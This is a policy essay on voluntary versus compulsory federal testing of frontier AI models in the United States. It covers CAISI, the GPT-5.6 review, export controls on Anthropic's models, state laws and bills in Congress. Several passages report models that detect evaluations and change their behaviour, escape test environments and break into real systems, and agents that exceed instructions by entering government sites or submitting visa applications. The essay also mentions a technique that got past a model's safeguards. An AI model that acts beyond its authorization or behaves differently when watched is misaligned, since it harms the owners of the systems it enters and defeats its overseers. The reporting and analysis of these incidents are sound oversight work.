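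The best argument for voluntary testing is probably that it makes companies more candid. An engineer who tells a regulator that a filter often fails may be giving it evidence for a fine, so the company's lawyers will want to approve every sentence. The center can't fine anyone. Developers have given it models with their safeguards removed, and in 2025 Anthropic let it attack successive versions of the company's filters. They might have been slower to do either for an agency that could sue them.

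Aviation offers a partial precedent. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no authority over them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly. But pilots value the waiver because the regulator could otherwise suspend their licenses. The example supports separating the people who study mistakes from the people who punish them, but not eliminating penalties.

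Another argument for voluntary tests is that they can keep pace with the technology. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A crash test can stay useful for many years, but an AI benchmark may stop distinguishing the best models within months. The center can drop an outdated test immediately, which is a good reason not to fix the tests in law. It is a weaker reason to make participation optional, because Congress could require developers to submit their models and let the center choose the tests.

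The government also learns about the technology from voluntary testing. Officials who have worked with an unreleased model can warn utilities about new kinds of attack, or tell Congress which proposed rules make sense. This benefit is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require the developer to change anything. Compulsory testing would provide this benefit too, though perhaps with less help from the company's engineers.

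### The argument against it

A developer can leave the program, limit the testers' access, give them the model only a few days before launch, or release it while the tests are still running. It can do any of these in good faith, because a manager with a launch date and a close competitor can easily decide that the company's own tests are enough.

The program also reaches the companies that least need persuading, because those that expect to do badly or dislike government involvement can stay out. Meta still had no agreement in early August 2026, and Chinese developers have little reason to want one. If only careful companies volunteer, good results for their models will be weak evidence about the rest.

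Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, including the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical AI, and considers the leading developers' voluntary commitments the weakest. One of his criteria comes from political scientist Mark Bovens, who held that an organization is accountable only if an overseer can see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. The FDA can do all three, since it reviews devices before sale, questions manufacturers, and can order recalls. CAISI sees what developers choose to show it and can ask for explanations, but it can't impose consequences.

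Rost acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgment. He also notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior. A legal duty to be tested would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one.

### Models that companies changed or held back

A change counts in favor of federal testing only if the company would not have made it anyway. OpenAI's quick repairs to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 meet this standard, because nobody knew about the flaws until the center found them. Companies will evidently repair a flaw they are shown if the fix is easy. It is less clear what they will do when a fix would delay a major product.

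OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best public example of a federal review affecting a launch. In late June 2026, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the model's release to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to around 20 companies on June 26.

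It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing those companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had approved them, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers first had to be cleared.

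The administration lifted the limits on July 7, and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later, 13 days after the limited launch. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that CAISI ran the review and that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were also involved. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

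If Altman is right, federal officials prompted changes to a leading model before most people could use it, though no law required testing. Neither side has published a list of the changes, which could have been major repairs to the safeguards or adjustments to the launch plan and the wording of a policy. Altman also had reason to give the review generous credit, since describing it as thorough made his product look safer and pleased the officials who had just approved it. OpenAI's safety documents for the model do not credit the center with finding any flaws, though the center's questions may still have led to changes.

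OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is also weak evidence that companies will cooperate when they face no threat. The request came about two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. Quartz (2026) reported that the company complied but said this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default. Two years of working with the center plausibly made the review faster, but the threat probably mattered more to OpenAI's decision to wait.

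Companies have also held models back without any known federal involvement. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls this a delay, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model.

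Anthropic did something similar two months later. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. He explained that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. He was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

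These decisions are good evidence against the strongest skeptical view, that a company will never give up revenue unless forced. But the companies credited their own staff and standards, so the decisions don't show that federal testing works. Both companies also acted under unusual pressure. OpenAI made its announcement the day before its president was due to attend a White House meeting on AI safety. Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while competitors overtook it. He wants new legislation that could let the center determine when a pause in training is warranted, so even he does not expect restraint by individual companies to be enough.

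### Short tests and missing ones

Some tests have also been rushed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them, and the company could still have truthfully said that outsiders had tested the model.

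In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing, and the company then failed to do appropriate security checks. If so, OpenAI overruled its worried employees but listened to them later the same year about GPT-6.1. As far as outsiders know, its agreement with CAISI did not require it to tell the government about the earlier warnings.

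Access has also shrunk at the government's request. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after the White House asked it to let American agencies test new models first. Because testing is voluntary, testers have no right to see a model if the company or another part of the government objects.

The center doesn't publish a list of the models it has examined, so outsiders can't tell how many American models have gone on sale without a federal test, or how often companies follow the center's advice. Most of the known cases come from companies that wanted to talk about them, which probably makes the program look more effective than it is.

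### The break-ins of summer 2026

CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their developers' testing environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a goal. These incidents are useful for judging voluntary testing because unauthorized hacking is close to the center of what the government says it is testing for.

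Most of what the public knows came from the companies. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that its models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta confirmed an incident of its own to CNN in August. According to The Indian Express, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

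OpenAI was slower to disclose problems in at least one case. In late September it revealed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some instances by entering government websites without authorization. The incidents dated from June, about three months earlier, according to a BBC story that lamplighter (2026) reposted as *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI may have told the government sooner, but neither the 2024 testing agreements nor the August framework is known to set a deadline for telling the public.

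There is no public sign that the center or any other federal agency discovered these incidents. This is a serious limit on what the testing program covers, though not necessarily a failure by its staff. The agreements provide for testing models before and after release. These incidents happened during companies' own tests, and in Anthropic's case the cause was partly a mistake in setting up the tests. Federal testers running a copy of the model with their own tools would have no chance to notice that mistake.

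However, they might have noticed the models' behavior. An evaluator can check whether an agent stops when it finds signs that it has left the test environment. The center may have run such a test and privately warned a developer, but if so, the warning either came too late or did not prevent the incidents. Otherwise, leaving system autonomy out of the center's 2025 mandate begins to look like a mistake.

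*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had identified the gap in January. It argued that outsiders should examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models that only its employees use, because a model can cause harm without being released. It also recommended a new review after every serious incident. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would benefit if companies adopted the proposal. Still, the summer's events supported this part of the argument.

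The incidents led OpenAI to pause training of its most advanced models in September until it had more safeguards, a bigger step than any company is known to have taken after a federal test. The break-in at Hugging Face also led to a class action in San Francisco alleging that OpenAI violated a state computer fraud law. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain internal records that the center has no power to demand.

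Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, welcomed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 but agreed with the skeptics, writing that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked the company to reconsider its release of GPT-6 Astra, and he was still waiting for answers to his questions about it at the end of September.

### The safety pledge of September 2026

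President Trump responded to the incidents with another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unauthorized hacking.

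The last point responds directly to the events of the summer. An auditor who examines a company's controls might find a badly isolated test that a federal evaluation of a finished model would miss. A board committee could also let worried employees raise concerns without going through executives who want to launch quickly. But Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

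The main weakness is that the audit reports go to the company's own board. The announced terms don't require the company to publish them or send them to the center, and they set no consequences for a bad report. It is also unclear what makes an auditor independent. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that the public accounts of the pledge don't mention. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. A body would supervise them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the accountants who audit listed companies.

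Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. None of the announced steps involves one company inspecting another. He also said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement.

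Six weeks later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported. The White House pointed instead to a new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. Either might eventually include some monitoring, but the White House did not describe them that way. For now, outsiders can check little beyond whether a company says it has hired an auditor.

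Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the agreement as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia has the better argument, because the companies' own controls had just failed. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the pledge a start, much as the White House had described the voluntary commitments of 2023.

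### Private assessors inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like an employee's. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

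| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Terms not public |
| Government's control over reports | None announced | None announced | Commerce Department and White House can withhold them |
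| Classified testing | None announced | None announced | Possible |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced | None |

When Anthropic made its October announcement, its other evaluators had less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. By November 30, CyberScoop listed SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR as having "employee-like access", so Anthropic may have extended the arrangement to them.

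On paper, the private assessors have two advantages over the center. They can see how a company uses and monitors its models internally, where the summer's trouble started, and they have a stated right to publish. The center's staff may know as much about a given model, but in June 2026 White House officials stopped its public reports with an instruction. If METR finds that Anthropic's controls are poor, the public is more likely to hear about it than if the center finds the same thing.

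OpenAI's terms are somewhat weaker than Anthropic's. An assessor with an agreed scope may be unable to investigate a problem that extends into another part of the company. If OpenAI requests a delay, the report could appear too late to affect a launch decision. How much these limits matter will depend on how often OpenAI uses them, which assessors could show by disclosing each redaction and delay.

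The center still has advantages over private assessors. It can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and its agreements with five developers let it compare their models under the same conditions. It also doesn't need a company's business, while private assessors may need continued access or payment from the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of private assessments, usually through individual contracts that the public never sees.

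The paper also grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matched the best practice in January 2026. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. METR's position at Anthropic looks like a move toward that level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible. Even six people with employee-like access could therefore miss something Anthropic wanted to hide.

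Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison accurately describes where they sit and what they can see, but bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has neither power, and Anthropic has announced nothing that would prevent it from ending the arrangement.

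## What can the federal government compel an AI developer to do?

Congress has not given anyone the kind of authority over AI developers that bank examiners have over banks, so the government has to rely on older, general powers meant for wars, sanctions, fraud and federal purchasing. President Trump considers these powers sufficient. In September 2026, he opposed new restrictions on AI companies and posted, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" according to Roll Call.

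He has a point, since in June the Commerce Department used one of these powers to get two of Anthropic's models switched off within hours. But none of the powers clearly lets the government require a test before release, and most would do little to stop a launch inside the United States.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The only federal duty ever aimed at frontier developers was a reporting requirement in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. The act lets the president collect information from companies about the country's capacity to support its defense. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. The people responsible can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

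Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so Biden was aiming at the next generation of models.

Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of full speed it would take about a month. The second threshold therefore covered companies that could easily cross the first.

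Developers had to tell the government about three things:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them from theft
- the results of their red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. A company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

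The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended both the reporting duty and the instruction behind the proposed rule.

Even at its strongest, the duty only required developers to report to the government. They never had to hand over a model, let officials test it, meet a safety standard or wait for a response before release. A developer could have reported that its model helped novices make a pathogen and then released it immediately. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a company that tested less had less to disclose.

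The reports would still have been useful because officials would have learned about a powerful model months before it existed, which is not known to happen under the center's testing agreements. The revocation left the underlying statute in place, so a president could restore the reporting duty with another order. Critics argued that Congress meant the statute for producing goods like steel and ammunition, not for overseeing software safety, but no court ruled on the question while the duty lasted.

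### The rest of the Defense Production Act

The act's best-known power lets the government make a company accept a federal contract and fill it before its other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A creative lawyer might argue that this second power would let the president reserve a new model for the people who defend power grids and banks.

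But the act bars the president from using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Computing power may be scarce, but a developer can serve the same model to the military and the public at once. The act is mainly meant to increase supply, so it is poorly suited to keeping a product off the market.

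Presidents have interpreted the Defense Production Act broadly before. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Subsidies are a weak precedent for a ban, though, because a company that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue. Congress must also renew most of the act periodically, which gives it a regular chance to narrow the president's powers.

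Apart from the reporting duty, the government is not known to have used the act to compel a frontier developer. In February 2026, however, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. The aim was to remove the company's restrictions on its models, whereas a safety regulator would usually want to impose restrictions.

### Export controls

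The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. New export rules often take months, but the department can immediately require a single company to get a license by sending it an "is informed" letter. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Nvidia received such letters about selling its chips to China as recently as 2025.

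Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to prosecute the company if it disobeyed. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, a much more serious penalty than any in the Defense Production Act.

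The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the result made a cyberweapon operable and complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

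Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but eight other models did the same when Anthropic gave them the task, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government forced a model offline over something people could do with much weaker ones.

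The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick cited a provision on emerging technologies and another on military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual support for the worry about foreign spies, given the models' reported capabilities. But the firm knows of no precedent for using such a provision against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

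It is even less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside its rules as long as no underlying technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

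The government has two reasonable replies. Rozenshtein points out that export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon. Officials could also argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it enough questions and training their own model on the answers.

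Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers both. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous outputs. As for distillation, export rules already allow a company to give foreigners in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer could slowly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make the compiled program a deemed export, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model one either.

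The case against the letter therefore looks stronger than the case for it, at least for a ban this broad. A letter limited to the weights would be much easier to defend, but it would not affect ordinary customers.

No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive canceled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress has also exempted export decisions from most normal agency procedures and from the usual form of court review, so a company has fewer arguments against them than against an ordinary regulation.

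The department lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research. The letter led to more publicly documented concessions in 18 days than the center's agreement with the company had in almost two years.

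It did so without any published standard. Anthropic had let the government examine the model before release, and HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such reviews can be if companies that cooperate may still face controls. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the White House's testing framework "voluntary" in name only. But under a real licensing system, a developer would know what it had to do to get a license, and Anthropic wrote that the letter did not even specify the security concern.

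In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, allows the government to block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad.

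Officials using IEEPA rather than export controls would not have to argue that remote access is an export, because, as Harvard Law Review notes, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", such as books and films, and that protection may well cover a model's answers. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges may resist other broad readings of it.

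The more basic problem is that IEEPA requires a foreign threat. If an American company's model endangered Americans, the president would have to explain what was foreign about the danger. No president is known to have used IEEPA against an American frontier developer. Biden's order relied on IEEPA for a proposed rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

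### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

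The FTC's power over deceptive practices could make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one without that testing, the FTC could bring a case even though no law required the test. This applies only to promises that companies make publicly and clearly enough to mislead someone. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so customers are unlikely to have relied on their terms. A company can also avoid the risk by making fewer or weaker public promises.

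Unfairness is harder to apply. If someone uses a model to attack a water utility, most of the people harmed will never have used the model, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that the developer, more than the attacker, caused the harm. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It normally gets an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company violates that order.

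The FTC's power to demand information may be more useful. The agency can order companies to file special reports on their business without accusing them of anything, and courts can enforce those orders. It sent such orders to several frontier developers in 2024, about investments in AI companies, and in 2025, about chatbots that act as companions. In 2023 it opened an investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements about people and the company's handling of data. None of these inquiries is known to have forced a developer to change or delay a model because of a catastrophic risk.

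This power could matter to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump set up in October 2026. The FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence co-lead it (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026).

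By the middle of the month the task force had told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A White House task force has no power to fine anyone, and it is unclear which law, if any, would let it punish a company that failed to report. The FTC could make much the same demand enforceable by ordering special reports. Companies would typically have about 45 days to reply, which is far too slow for an emergency but adequate for regular reporting.

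### Federal purchasing

The government can also set conditions as a customer. An agency could require its AI suppliers by contract to give the center every new model a month before launch, and the requirement would be enforceable in court. This is probably the simplest way to make testing binding without a new law.

The center already has a small part in federal purchasing. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The center agreed to support the evaluation of AI models for USAi, a platform that federal employees use to try them. NIST describes the center's role as support, so GSA presumably still decides which models to offer, but a developer could still lose some business if its model does badly in an evaluation.

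Purchasing rules limit the government's ability to require testing through contracts. Agencies generally have to let companies compete, and the conditions they set should relate to what they are buying. An agency could easily justify testing a model that federal employees will use, but it would be harder to justify demanding access to one that the developer sells only to the public. Companies can also avoid the conditions by turning down the contract, and the conditions don't reach Chinese developers, which have no such contracts.

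The government has used its purchasing power against a frontier developer, but not to make a model safer. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," the first time an American company had received that label, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

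Anthropic challenged the label in court. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and others later urged the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, a request that suggests a smaller panel of judges had already ruled for the government. The episode shows that losing federal business can be a serious punishment, and that officials can use the threat of it to demand fewer restrictions on a model.

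### One week before a release

Suppose that a week before a new model's planned release, the center's testers find that it can guide an unskilled person through an attack on the power grid. The developer disagrees with the finding and refuses to delay the release.

The center can warn the company and tell the commerce secretary, but it has no power to do more. White House officials can call the developer the same day and ask for a delay, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

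If the developer still refuses, the president cannot forbid the release without a statute that authorizes it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The table shows what each power might do. The speeds are rough estimates, except for the export letter, which has a precedent from June.

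| Who could act | Under what law | What they could do | How fast | Would it stop the American launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Export controls | Require a license for foreign users | Immediately, once the secretary signs a letter | Only if the developer cannot separate foreign users |
| President and Treasury | IEEPA | Block dealings with foreigners | Days | Probably not |
| President | Defense Production Act | Demand information or priority for federal orders | Days to weeks | Probably not |
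| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Ask a court for an injunction | Weeks | Possibly, if the company lied about safety |
| Federal agencies | Purchasing rules and contracts | Stop buying from the developer | Days | No |

Only an export letter would likely work within the week. Lutnick could sign one on Tuesday, and the developer would then face criminal penalties if it gave foreigners access without a license. It would probably postpone the launch, as Anthropic in effect had to do after launching.

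But a developer that expected this could check its customers' identity documents in advance and launch on Monday for American citizens and permanent residents. The letter would not stop an American criminal from using the model. The developer could also ask a judge to suspend the letter. Judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security, so the developer might lose at first even with the better legal argument.

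If the developer planned to publish the weights, a letter sent after publication would come too late. The developer might also argue that publication would take the model outside export rules, which generally exempt published software.

How much export law can help also depends on the kind of danger. If the model helped people make biological weapons, officials could use a section of the export rules written for such weapons, which would fit better than the one on military intelligence. If the danger was that the model might escape the developer's control, export law would help little. American employees using a model inside an American company are not exporting anything, and the break-ins of summer 2026 began during the companies' own tests.

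A finding by the center would not trigger any of these steps, because no law requires the commerce secretary to act on such a finding or to wait for one before acting. The June letter followed a report by Amazon's researchers. The secretary could ignore the center's warning out of trust in the developer, or send a letter without a warning out of dislike for the developer.

### What the states require

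California and New York have imposed standing duties on AI developers that federal law lacks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

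New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Neither law would therefore stop the launch in the power grid example. California could penalize the developer if it lied about the risk or broke its published plan.

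Neither state requires government testing. Illinois comes closest, requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They add that California passed a separate law in September 2026 for approving independent evaluators, but the law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

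If Congress displaced these laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have to publish safety plans, report accidents by a deadline or prepare for the Illinois audits. They could still do so voluntarily, and the FTC could still pursue those that made false claims, but it would have less to check if a company stopped publishing its plans. Victims might still be able to sue under ordinary state law, depending on how Congress worded the statute. The Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one of June 12, but officials would have lost one of the more reliable ways of learning that a letter was needed.

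## Which bills in Congress would make testing binding?

Most of the bills that would displace state laws would impose federal duties in their place, and some of those duties include compulsory testing. In 2024 Congress was considering only whether to make the center permanent. The most developed proposal now is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would assign testing to private organizations and does not mention the center.

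### From a permanent office to compulsory tests

In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to write US AISI into law and have it develop voluntary standards. That September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a House bill with much the same aim. Committees approved both bills, but neither passed before that Congress ended.

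Young and Cantwell tried again in 2026 with S. 3952, which would establish the center in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute. Either would make the office more durable, but neither would require developers to submit models.

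Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went much further in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some of the tests would be classified. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists the dangers the tests would cover, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

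The Senate bill would require developers to take part in testing and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a system without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill counts open-source publication as a release, so it would cover the open models that the White House framework leaves out. It doesn't require a passing result, so a developer could still release a model that did badly, at least until Congress acted on a plan for permanent oversight that the department would have to write.

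### The June draft and its private verifiers

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed EO 14409, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would do more for the center than any other proposal. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would give the center $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, income from fees, and permission to pay technical experts more than the civil service allows.

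The draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the center's director 27 duties, from evaluating American and foreign models to keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. It also entitles the director to join any White House interagency process on AI policy. That right would have been useful in June, when the center had only a marginal part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

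The compulsory part of the draft relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which Kalkar and colleagues describe as licensed, expert-led bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. Under the draft, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire an IVO to check whether the plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. The center would license the IVOs, read their reports, discipline bad IVOs and refer violations to the attorney general. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

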